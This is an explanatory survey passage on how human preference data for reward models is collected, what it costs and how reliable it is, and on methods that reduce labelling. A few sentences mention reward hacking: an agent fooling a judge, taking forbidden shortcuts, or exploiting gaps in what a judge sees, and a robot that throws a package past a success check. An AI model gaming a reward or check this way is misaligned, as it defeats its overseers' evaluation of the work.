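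A language model can easily generate 600,000 answers, so its developers have little reason to reuse them. A hospital may have only 775 patient records, but the proof suggests that it could partly make up for the shortage by using each record in many comparisons. Each record would have to appear in 774 comparisons, however, and the judges could still identify only the best of the treatments the hospital had recorded.

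## The size and cost of real preference datasets

The scaling experiments used reward models as judges, but human-labeled datasets show how much labeling developers have been able to pay for. The best-documented ones hold about 40,000 to 1.4 million comparisons. Much larger collections rely on forum votes or on labels from language models.

### How large the datasets are

Dataset sizes are hard to compare because some papers count comparisons and others count prompts. Papers can also report different counts for the same dataset. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), paid labellers compared 64,832 pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives 92,000 comparisons for the same OpenAI data, and *Llama 2* gives 176,625. OpenAI also released comparisons it had made for evaluation, which may explain part of the difference.

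*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's dataset for InstructGPT's reward model, which had about 33,000 prompts with four to nine ranked answers each. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, so the dataset contained between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together. The number of prompts is therefore a better guide than the number of pairs to how much the reward model had to learn from.

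Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2, more than eight times as many as in Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Its annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between answers from two versions of the model. The reward models were still becoming more accurate when collection ended. On their smaller dataset, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 per cent. Three doublings, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, therefore gained only about 3 per cent, in line with the slow returns in the scaling experiments.

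Volunteers can supply comparisons too. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two language models the same question and vote for the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 people in the site's first nine months or so.

More recent human datasets are not necessarily larger. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 pairs of answers, fewer than OpenAI had in 2020, but three to five people judged each pair, which makes at least 121,000 judgments. The datasets that have grown need few new human labels. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned votes on a public forum into about 15 million pairs, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million existing pairs and kept 26 million.

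| Dataset | Size | Unit | Source of the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 64,832 | Comparisons of two summaries | Paid labellers, usually one per pair |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 33,000 | Prompts, each with 4–9 ranked answers | About 40 contractors |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 1,418,091 | Comparisons of two chat answers | Paid annotators |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | About 240,000 | Votes between two chat answers | Volunteers |
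| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | 40,476 | Pairs of answers | 3–5 paid annotators per pair |
| WorldPM, 2025 | About 15 million | Pairs of forum answers | Votes by forum users |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 2025 | 26 million | Pairs of answers | Mostly language models and reward models |

### What 15 million forum votes can teach

To build the WorldPM dataset, Wang, Lin and colleagues paired answers to the same forum question and treated the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. They first trained a separate model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, the model trained on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, scored 84.4, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Stack Exchange also did best on the other four tests. The researchers therefore used only Stack Exchange and collected as many pairs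 as they could, about 15 million.

They then trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tracked the loss on 12 test sets during training. The effect of more data depended on what each test set measured.

| What the test measures | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fluent answers that are wrong or off the point | Steady improvement | Steady improvement | Steady improvement |
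| Choosing the correct answer in mathematics, code and similar subjects | No improvement | Better on some tests, worse on others | Steady improvement |
| Predicting which answer people or GPT-4 like better | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement |

Different preferences about style explain part of the last row. Early in training, the model identified the preferred forum answer 82 per cent of the time when that answer was longer, but only 57 per cent when it was shorter. More data raised the second figure without lowering the first, so the model was learning to rely less on length. Length and formatting have more influence on the choices of Chatbot Arena's volunteers and GPT-4, so a model that ignores these features predicts those choices less well. When Wang, Lin and colleagues corrected for style, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter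 one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still did not help. They suspect that forum voters and the judges in these tests disagree about other things too.

The 15 million forum pairs were more useful as preparation for a small set of human comparisons. In one experiment, the researchers trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 expert comparisons. Its accuracy on a coding test was 60.8 per cent without the forum data and 69.3 per cent with it. With 800,000 comparisons, the forum data raised accuracy only from 72.2 to 73.5 per cent. Results on other tests varied, and some scores fell slightly. A model seems to learn a good deal from forum votes about what makes a sound answer, and then learns from the human comparisons what a particular group of people wants.

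### Why pooling datasets is not enough

A developer who cannot afford new labels can combine all the public datasets, but the huge increase in data brought no benefit when Liu and colleagues tested this. They trained the same kind of reward model on each of the popular public datasets and then on all of them together. The model trained on the combined data scored 68.9 on average across seven tests, while the best model trained on a single dataset scored 69.4. The model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, which has only about 40,000 pairs, scored 68.2. The half-point gap between the combined data and the best single dataset is too small to show that pooling does harm.

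Conflicting preferences are one likely reason. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that a reward model trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to fall back on superficial features such as text format. If short answers are preferred in one dataset and long ones in another, no single score can fit both, and minimising the loss trains the model on whatever weak pattern they share.

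Their remedy was to check the data in two stages. In the first stage, they repeated three steps eight times:

1. Annotators checked a sample of pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model and tested it on this sample.
2. Software searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those the reward model had judged wrongly or with little confidence, and retrieved up to eight for each.
3. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples.

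The second stage needed no further human checking. The researchers trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs. They then used it, the best first-stage model and the language models together to filter tens of millions of remaining pairs.

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data did not improve the reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. With 290,000 checked pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters overtook the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. The finished reward model, trained on 26 million pairs, averaged 85.8 on the seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the earlier one. A language model trained with the finished reward model also scored higher on four tests of chat quality than one trained with the group's previous reward models.

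Human checking raised the average score much more when annotators had guidance and tools for checking the answers. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points. In a separate test of human checking, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good answer to that particular question should contain increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search engines and language models for checking facts and code, increased it to 3.2 points.

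Liu and colleagues' results also qualify WorldPM's finding about taste. On a test made from Chatbot Arena votes, their final model scored 77.3 and the earlier 70-billion-parameter model scored 64.2, so better data can improve predictions of what people like. Some of this gain may be specific to Chatbot Arena, since two of the public datasets they examined come from there. A model trained only on the larger one did better on this test than models trained on any other single dataset, but it did poorly on average.

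### How the data are bought

Before OpenAI's summarisation project, another team had found that its labellers approved of summaries the researchers considered poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore did many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labellers before writing instructions for a larger group. In paid training, new labellers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They could stay if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

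The researchers paid the labellers by the hour. Before seeing the original post, the labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Between 10 and 20 per cent of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with the others. The training set took thousands of hours of labelling and a lot of the researchers' own time.

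Comparing responses on specialised subjects requires annotators with relevant expertise. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the suppliers recruited more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators who judged code needed software engineering experience, and those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree. Annotators had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but could not use language models.

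The choice of annotation company may also affect the ratings. Scale AI's annotators, who judged English answers and code for NVIDIA, often rated one answer "better". Annotators from another company, Translated, judged answers in the other languages and more often chose "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, but the prompts in other languages may also have been easier, which would have made the answers more alike.

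In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook on RLHF, Lambert puts the price of a smaller data contract at about $500,000. The buyer and the supplier first agree on detailed instructions covering unusual cases and the qualities that matter most. They use the early weekly batches to calibrate the process, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of these than of later batches for poor quality. The buyer hopes the new data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Even experienced teams may spend millions of dollars on data they never use in a finished model.

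The price of one judgment depends on how much work it involves. Liu and colleagues estimate $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each pair taking 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. At those rates, the total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels would have cost $8,000 to $82,000. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so the true cost was higher. Written feedback is more expensive. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports spending $40,000 on a dataset of about 6,400 Reddit posts, with human-written summaries and criticism of a model's summaries. This is about $6 per post, including human evaluations.

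Very little of this data is public. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish it. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent public releases are NVIDIA's. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Many new teams avoid the expense of human data by using AI-generated labels or existing reward models.

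### How often people agree

Two people who compare the same answers often choose differently. In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time on one set of summaries. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. A separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3 per cent of the time, so screening labellers does not guarantee higher agreement.

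A simple calculation shows what a rate of 72 per cent means. Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that each labeller finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72$$

This gives $p = 0.83$. A majority of three such labellers would be right 92 per cent of the time and would agree with a fourth equally reliable person 78 per cent of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 per cent, close to the predicted 78 per cent.

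However, if there are plenty of pairs, it is better to ask three people about three different pairs than about the same one. Under the same assumptions, one label carries about 0.35 bits of information about the right answer, and the majority choice of three people carries about 0.61. Three labels on three different pairs carry 1.04 bits in total. This supports OpenAI's decision to collect only one label for most pairs. But if a hospital has few patient records and no new ones to compare, second and third opinions on the same pair still add information.

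Agreement also depends on how different the two items are. OpenAI's rates ranged from about 65 per cent for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85 per cent for the most proficient on the easiest. Reward models are also more accurate when the difference is larger. On Meta's helpfulness data, the Llama 2 reward model matched the annotator's choice in 80.7 per cent of pairs where the annotator had called one answer significantly better, but in only 54.7 per cent where the difference was negligible. A low average accuracy can therefore be due to close pairs or a poor reward model.

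HelpSteer3-Preference reports much higher agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues calculated it after removing much of the disagreement, so it cannot be compared with OpenAI's 72 per cent. Their annotators gave ratings from −3, if the first answer was much better, to 3, if the second was. If five people answered −3, −1, 2, 2 and 3, the researchers kept the three closest ratings (2, 2 and 3) and averaged them. The dataset then records that the second answer is better, but not that two of the five people preferred the first. If even the three closest ratings differed by more than 2 points, the researchers dropped the pair of answers.

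Developers disagree about whether such cleaning helps. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Anthropic left ties and the weakest preferences out of its 2022 data. Stiennon and colleagues tested a similar filter and found that it usually made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still helped. Leaving out the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either. Cleaning can also remove the views of people who consistently want something different from the majority, and an accuracy score may not show this loss.

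### When one judgment takes minutes or hours

The 2017 contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds to compare two short clips of a robot. Answers from Llama 2 averaged 234 tokens (words or parts of words), so two answers come to roughly 350 words, or about a minute and a half of reading at 240 words a minute. At that speed, reading the answers in all of Meta's comparisons once would take about 35,000 hours.

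Comparisons take longer still when people have to watch an agent carry out a whole task. In the MineRL BASALT competition, agents played the video game Minecraft and had to find a cave, make and photograph a waterfall, pen up a pair of animals or build a house that matched its village. None of these tasks has a score. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,049 comparisons of such attempts, each made by a person who had seen videos of two players. The work took 65 online workers a total of 273 hours, or 5.4 minutes per comparison.

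The last row of the table below is a calculation for a pair of hour-long recordings of a software agent or robot at work, assuming the judge watches both in full.

| What a person compares | Time per comparison | Time for 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Two robot clips of 1–2 seconds | 3–5 seconds | About 1 hour |
| Two Llama 2 answers, reading time only | About 1.5 minutes | About 24 hours |
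| Two summaries of a Reddit post | About 2 minutes or more | 31 hours or more |
| Two attempts at a Minecraft task | 5.4 minutes | 90 hours |
| Two recordings of one hour each | 2 hours | 2,000 hours |

One person would need a working year to compare a thousand pairs of hour-long recordings, and about 65 years to make as many comparisons as OpenAI's 2020 dataset contains.

Judges in the Minecraft study may have saved time by skipping parts of the recordings. Human demonstrations of the house-building task averaged 6.5 minutes, so two videos of that length would last 13 minutes. The judges spent only 6.2 minutes on each comparison for this task, including writing their answers, so either many of the agents' videos were shorter or the judges did not watch everything at normal speed.

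A judge could also look only at the finished product, such as the house or a working computer program. This is quicker, but the judge cannot tell whether the agent damaged the village or took a forbidden shortcut on the way. The agent could also fool the judge in the same way the grasping robot fooled its evaluators.

Milani and colleagues asked judges several questions about each pair of videos. Judges chose the better player, then answered questions about what each player had achieved and which seemed more human. The 3,049 comparisons produced 27,905 answers, or about nine per comparison. Judges also explained each choice in writing, in 37 words on average. Answering the extra questions takes time, but much less than watching another pair of videos.

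Recording the human demonstrations took even longer than judging the agents. The same dataset includes nearly 14,000 videos, totaling 361 hours, of people doing the four tasks, along with every key press and mouse movement.

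## Ways to need fewer human labels

Asking people for reasons, or for the best of several items, gets more information from each judgment. Other methods involve choosing which judgments to collect, using unlabelled recordings, describing outcomes nobody has recorded, or doing without a human judge.

### Choosing the questions

Active query selection searches a pool of unlabelled clips for the pairs whose labels would improve the reward model most. The 2017 ensemble of three networks was a crude way to do this and helped little. Calculating how much information each label is expected to provide is more exact, but it requires many candidate reward functions that fit the labels collected so far, and training a separate neural network for each is slow.

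Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, produce the candidates more cheaply with a method called PreferenceEKF. For a robot like Hopper, their reward model has about 5,000 adjustable weights. A full description of the uncertainty would need a table showing how an error in each weight relates to an error in every other, with 25 million entries. Zhou and Biyik assume that the useful changes to the network lie along only 200 directions, which shrinks the table to 40,000 entries. The method has four steps:

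1. Gradient descent trains the network on eight labelled pairs, and the software saves 200 snapshots of the weights to find the directions in which they moved.
2. An extended Kalman filter, which engineers also use to track vehicles from noisy measurements, keeps a best estimate of the network's position along those directions and of the remaining uncertainty.
3. The software draws 100 reward models from this estimate, calculates the expected information of the candidate pairs, and shows the best pair to the judge.
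4. The filter updates the estimate with the new answer alone, without retraining on the old ones.

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 offline tasks, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of interacting with the environment. The tasks included walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. A program answered 60 questions per task, with 5 to 15 per cent of its answers wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted new answers as well as or better than four other methods, and trained about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The 2017 robot tasks took 700 labels each, but those agents had to learn from scratch, so the 60 and 700 labels are not directly comparable.

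Little of PreferenceEKF's success came from choosing better questions; learning more from each answer mattered more. On a measure of how quickly a reward model learned to predict new answers, choosing questions actively rather than at random raised the ordinary ensemble's score by 0.12. It raised PreferenceEKF's score by only 0.01, which could be due to chance (p = 0.077). When both used active choice, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, so even with random questions it scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with active choice.

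When Zhou and Biyik repeated the test with crowd-sourced human comparisons, active choice no longer beat random choice for any of the five methods, and none of the methods predicted the human answers well. They think this is probably because the annotators wanted different things, while each method assumed a single set of preferences. Models that allow for disagreement among raters might do better. If people disagree about a pair, the reward model may stay uncertain about it however often the software asks, so choosing the most uncertain pairs can waste questions.

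Active choice also needs a pool of candidate pairs to choose from. Each task had 150,000 pairs, or 2,500 for every question asked. About 550 clips are enough to form that many pairs, so the number of clips need not be enormous. But if the clips are all alike, no pair will make an informative question.

### Getting more from unlabelled trajectories

PEBBLE (2021), by Lee, Smith and Abbeel, makes use of behaviour that people never judge. The agent explores before people give any feedback, and it earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The first clips people judge then show varied behaviour instead of aimless twitching. PEBBLE also recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes, so old experience stays useful for training.

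SURF (2022), by Park, Seo and colleagues, creates more training examples without asking for more human labels. If the reward model is confident about an unlabelled pair of clips, SURF uses its prediction as the label. It also trims labelled clips at different points and trains on the shorter versions. A confident prediction may still be wrong, and training on it then reinforces the error. Trimming assumes that a person would give the shorter clips the same label, which is doubtful if the cut removes the landing from a backflip.

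#### Ten comparisons and a thousand recordings

OPRIDE, the method that needed as few as ten comparisons per robot-arm task, starts from a fixed dataset and chooses questions based on their effect on the policy. Yang and colleagues illustrate why with an example in which two actions lead to a dead end and have very uncertain immediate rewards, while two others lead to good situations and have known rewards. A method designed to learn an accurate reward function will ask about the dead-end actions, although no good policy would take either.

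OPRIDE therefore compares estimates of long-term value. It trains two reward models on the answers so far, and for each one a value function $V$ that predicts the total future reward. It then picks the pair of clips A and B that maximises

$$\left| \left(V_1(A) - V_1(B)\right) - \left(V_2(A) - V_2(B)\right) \right|$$

For example, suppose $V_1$ gives clip A a score of 8 and clip B a score of 3, while $V_2$ gives them 4 and 6. A leads by 5 under $V_1$ and trails by 2 under $V_2$, so the disagreement is 7. A person's preference for either clip would count against one of the two functions.

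With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE's published average over ten robot-arm tasks was 65.3, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance (the ten task scores average 67.3). The next-best method averaged 57.0, and one that chose questions by disagreement between reward models averaged 30.4. Yang and colleagues also varied how OPRIDE chose questions, keeping the rest of the method the same. Over seven tasks, the average score was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions chosen by disagreement about rewards, and 83 with questions chosen by disagreement about values. Active choice can therefore greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but the kind of uncertainty it uses matters. On a hammering task, performance rose from 50 with ten comparisons to 79 with 30, then hardly changed with up to 100 comparisons.

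Those results used computer-generated answers. In a test on five Atari games, 15 people each made 50 comparisons per game, and OPRIDE beat four other methods on every game. In Breakout it scored 257, while the next-best method scored 154. This is better evidence that the method works with human answers than Zhou and Biyik found for theirs. However, the test did not include a version of OPRIDE that asked random questions, so it does not show how much the choice of questions contributed.

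The result with ten labels also depended heavily on the recordings. Each robot-arm dataset contained 1,000 trajectories. 50 came from a noisy version of a program that could do the task, and the other 950 came from the same program with most of its actions replaced by random ones. When Yang and colleagues trained policies with every reward set to zero, the policies averaged 37 over seven tasks, compared with 60 for OPRIDE. On a pushing task, the zero-reward policy scored 57.5 and OPRIDE scored 59.1. Offline training keeps a policy close to the recorded behaviour, so it can learn some skill from the recordings whatever the reward is.

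Yang and colleagues' theory separates the two needs. Apart from slowly growing logarithms, their upper limit on how far the policy falls short of the best one has the form

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{a}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $N$ is the size of the dataset and $K$ the number of comparisons. The constant $a$ is larger when the recordings cover good behaviour poorly, and $b$ is larger when the reward function is more complicated. The table sets both to 1 for illustration.

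| Recordings | Limit with 10 comparisons | Limit with 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

With only 25 recordings, no number of comparisons can bring the limit below 0.20.

### Asking before any trajectory exists

People can also compare outcomes that nobody has recorded. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses imagined trajectories for this. In a pandemic, for instance, a person might choose between few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so a trajectory's return depends only on the total of each feature, and a person can compare these totals without seeing a recording.

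The method starts with a written description of the task and a list of what the agent can observe. Two instances of the language model Gemini 3, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, discuss what people might care about. They turn the discussion into a small set of features, each with a program to measure it and a plausible range. The software then draws random feature totals from those ranges to make imagined trajectories, and picks the pair whose comparison is most uncertain given the answers so far. The two trajectories differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier. The answers determine how much weight each feature gets in the reward function.

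As a simplified example of how questions narrow down a weight, suppose earlier answers show that one extra critical case is as bad as somewhere between 2 and 10 extra days of lockdown. A useful question is whether the person would accept one extra case in return for 6 fewer days. If so, the case is less bad than 6 days of lockdown, and if not, it is worse. A question about 12 fewer days would be wasted, because the person would accept under every weight that is still possible. Neither outcome has to be realistic, provided that the person can decide between them.

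Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulations of pandemic rules, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, with two different goals for each. They scored how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 simulated trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). With 2,000 noisy computer-generated comparisons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.94 for the pandemic goals and 0.74 and 0.71 for the insulin goals. A score of 0.74 means that 87 per cent of pairs of trajectories were in the right order. When the researchers instead had Gemini write the reward function directly from a detailed description of the true insulin reward, the result scored 0.21 for one goal and 0.84 for the other.

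Imagined trajectories did not require more comparisons than trajectories from the simulator. However, they had an advantage in the test because their reward function used only a few well-chosen features, while the competing reward functions had to learn from raw observations. When the researchers built imagined trajectories from raw observations too, the insulin scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07, so much of the benefit comes from the features.

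#### Whether this removes the need for trajectories

In principle, imagined trajectories can replace simulated ones for learning the reward, but the main experiment still used simulated trajectories indirectly. The true reward applies to actual steps in the simulator, so it could not score an imagined total. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a substitute that could, using the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories that later served as the test, so some information from the test set reached the labels. A human judge would not need the substitute, but no people took part, and the researchers leave open whether people can reason about outcomes that may be physically impossible.

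A second experiment avoided the problem by having Gemini label the imagined pairs using the kind of goal description a careful person might write. The scores were 0.85 and 0.89 for the insulin goals and 0.74 for one of the pandemic goals. For one traffic goal, the method did worse than having Gemini write the reward function, which scored only 0.27. These results support the idea more convincingly, but they also show that it can fail.

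The exception does not extend to training a policy, which the researchers did not attempt. The method could reveal what a patient wants from treatment before anyone has collected data on that patient, but an insulin controller also has to learn how blood sugar responds to a dose. Imagined totals contain no information about that, so learning it still takes patient records or a simulator fitted to them. The method also doesn't reduce the number of labels by itself, since it used 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons where OPRIDE used ten.

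### Replacing the human judge

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can compare clips in place of a person. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini to compare clips from four simulated robot-arm tasks. For each pair, they gave Gemini a one-line description of the goal and the first, middle and last frame of each clip. Gemini described and compared the clips, then gave a preference based on that analysis. The researchers trained the policy directly on these preferences, without a separate reward model, by making the actions in preferred clips more likely.

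Gemini labelled 10,000 comparisons per task in about ten hours, or 3.6 seconds each. The contractors in 2017 were about as fast, so using Gemini saves people's time rather than making each label faster, although a computer can also label many pairs at once. Gemini's labels were right 69 to 81 per cent of the time. Policies trained on them succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 78 per cent for policies trained on correct labels and 52 per cent for policies that copied the recordings. Gemini's labels therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement over copying that correct labels did.

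The large number of labels made up for some of their errors. If the errors were random, a label that is right 70 per cent of the time would carry 0.12 bits of information about the correct answer, and 10,000 of them would carry as much as about 1,200 perfect labels. But systematic errors do not average out. A judge that sees three frames per clip always misses what happens between them, and a policy can learn to exploit that omission.

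When two clips both show failures, a vision-language model asked to compare them may report a difference that doesn't exist. The same research group therefore tried ratings in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Gemini rated one clip at a time on a short scale such as "bad", "average" and "good". They tested this on three robot-arm tasks with 10,000 ratings each, and on four types of household task with 1,500 ratings in total. The method did best on six of the seven. An earlier method based on comparisons, given the same number of labels, learned almost nothing in the household tasks.

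Early in training, nearly every clip is bad, so a reward model trained on ratings can reduce its loss by predicting "bad" for everything. To prevent this, Luu and colleagues included every rating level in each training batch and gave rarer ratings more weight. A few wrong ratings can dominate the cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit, so the team replaced it with the absolute error, which cannot exceed 2 for any one clip. This change helped most. Assuming that a fixed 10 per cent of ratings were wrong, much as Christiano and colleagues had done for human comparisons, did not help. Four rating levels worked worse than two or three.

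Both studies used Gemini 1.5, a model from 2024, and newer models may make fewer errors. The Skywork-Reward-V2 project showed that people still have a role in checking the labels. AI labeling also requires recorded episodes to label. The comparison study had 2,500 for each simulated task, about half of them successful, and 100 for each task on a real robot, which a person had to steer by keyboard to record them.

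### Checking success automatically

Some tasks need no human labels because a program can check the result, for example whether a block is in a bowl or a sum is correct. The agent receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. This requires a precise definition of success and an agent that sometimes succeeds while exploring. If it never succeeds, every attempt receives a reward of 0, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

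Even when success is possible, a learned reward can do better by recognising partial progress, as in Enduro. In household tasks that involved picking up and putting down objects, agents trained on Gemini's ratings did better than agents rewarded only for success. With 50 human demonstrations to learn from, a real robot opened a drawer in 60 per cent of attempts when trained with ratings and 37 per cent when trained with the automatic reward.

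Automatic checks of success can also supply comparisons, since a successful attempt is presumably better than a failed one. Zhou and Biyik labelled recordings of real robot arms this way, but they needed enough successes and failures for the same task. Many tasks in the collection had too few recordings or far too many failures, and only three were suitable. So even without human labelling, they were limited by the available trajectories.

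#### When success is not enough

Checking only the result misses how the agent achieved it. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier system, Eureka, on a task where a humanoid robot has to walk behind a package and push it gently to a target. In Eureka, a language model writes several reward functions as code, software trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best reward function using numerical results. Eureka's robot threw the package to the target, which the success check could not distinguish from a gentle push.

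Their own system adds a vision-language model that watches videos of each policy. It scores how well the policy follows each part of the instruction, such as standing behind the package or keeping contact with it, and describes what went wrong. The language model then rewrites the reward function to correct those faults. On four humanoid tasks, the system succeeded about as often as Eureka and followed the instructions more closely. Another AI model judged how closely each system followed the instructions, so that result still needs confirmation from people.

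The system needs fewer human labels but many environment steps. For the humanoid tasks, it trained eight policies in each of five rounds, with 10 million steps per policy, for a total of 400 million. For a set of tabletop tasks, it took a billion steps, 20 times as many as one of the 2017 Atari agents used.

### Which resource each method saves

Most of these methods save labels by using trajectories that already exist or that a simulator can produce. Only imagined trajectories and automatic checks remove the need for recordings to judge, and even with these, the policy still has to learn everything about its environment.

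| Method | Human labels | Trajectories to judge | Environment steps to train the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions (PreferenceEKF) | 68 per task, but active choice gave no gain with crowd-sourced labels | Not saved: a pool of 150,000 pairs | No new steps, because recordings replace them |
| Exploration and reuse (PEBBLE, SURF) | Saved | Not saved: a simulator supplies them | PEBBLE reuses old steps but adds exploration |
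| Questions about value (OPRIDE) | 10 per robot-arm task | Not saved: 1,000 per task | No new steps, because recordings replace them |
| Imagined trajectories | Not saved: 1,000–2,000, unless an AI model labels them | Saved | Not saved |
| AI comparisons or ratings | All replaced | Not saved: 2,500 episodes per simulated task in the comparison study | None for the comparisons; new simulator steps for the ratings |
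| Automatic checks | All replaced | Saved | Not saved: up to a billion when a language model also designs the reward |

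## Learning a separate reward function for each person or agent

All the methods above learn a single reward function. That is not enough when people want different things from one system, such as a chatbot, or when agents in a shared environment each pursue their own reward, as drivers do on a road. In either case, a reward function learned from everyone's combined comparisons may not match what any one person or agent wants.

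*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another user prefers the reverse. Suppose each picks their favourite 88 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2 under the Bradley-Terry model. If both users make equally many comparisons, the formal answer is chosen half the time. A reward model trained on the pooled comparisons then gives the two answers the same score, and more comparisons only make that estimate more precise. A similar problem arises when two drivers approach the same gap in traffic. Each prefers the trajectory in which they go first, so the average of their rewards is the same whoever goes first.

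### The cost of asking everyone

The table shows what would happen if every person needed a reward function learned from 700 comparisons of 4 seconds each, roughly as in the human-labelled robot tasks of 2017. The figures are illustrative, since no one has tried this.

| People | Comparisons | Total human time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 47 minutes |
| 1,000 | 700,000 | 780 hours |
| 8.4 million, as in a very large city | 5.9 billion | 6.5 million hours |

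Each person would still spend only 47 minutes. If they were comparing chatbot answers, at a minute and a half per pair, they would spend 17.5 hours, which few users would accept.

A chatbot's developer can show everyone the same answers, so only the number of labels grows with the number of people. When modeling how particular drivers or patients behave, the number of trajectories grows too, because each person has to be recorded.

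### How much people disagree

People disagree about chatbot answers even within one country. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant picked a favourite from four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Three of the answers differed in the values they expressed. Someone writing about a loss, for instance, might want either a secular answer or one that affirms their religious faith. Preferences in every country centred on the balanced answers, but many people clearly preferred answers on one side or the other.

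Ordinary comparisons often fail to reveal such differences because language models write answers that are too alike. The researchers had 21 models write four answers to each prompt. On average, only 15 per cent of these sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values. If neither answer in a pair appeals to faith, collecting more labels on that pair cannot reveal who would have preferred one that does. When the researchers asked for four answers representing diverse values in a single request, the figure rose to 60 per cent. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

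Some developers only need to know how opinions are distributed in a population, which takes fewer people than learning each person's reward function. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They used the answers of up to 20 of these people to predict how the other 19 had answered. One method averaged the answers and moved the average towards a prior guess, while the other trained a model to combine them.

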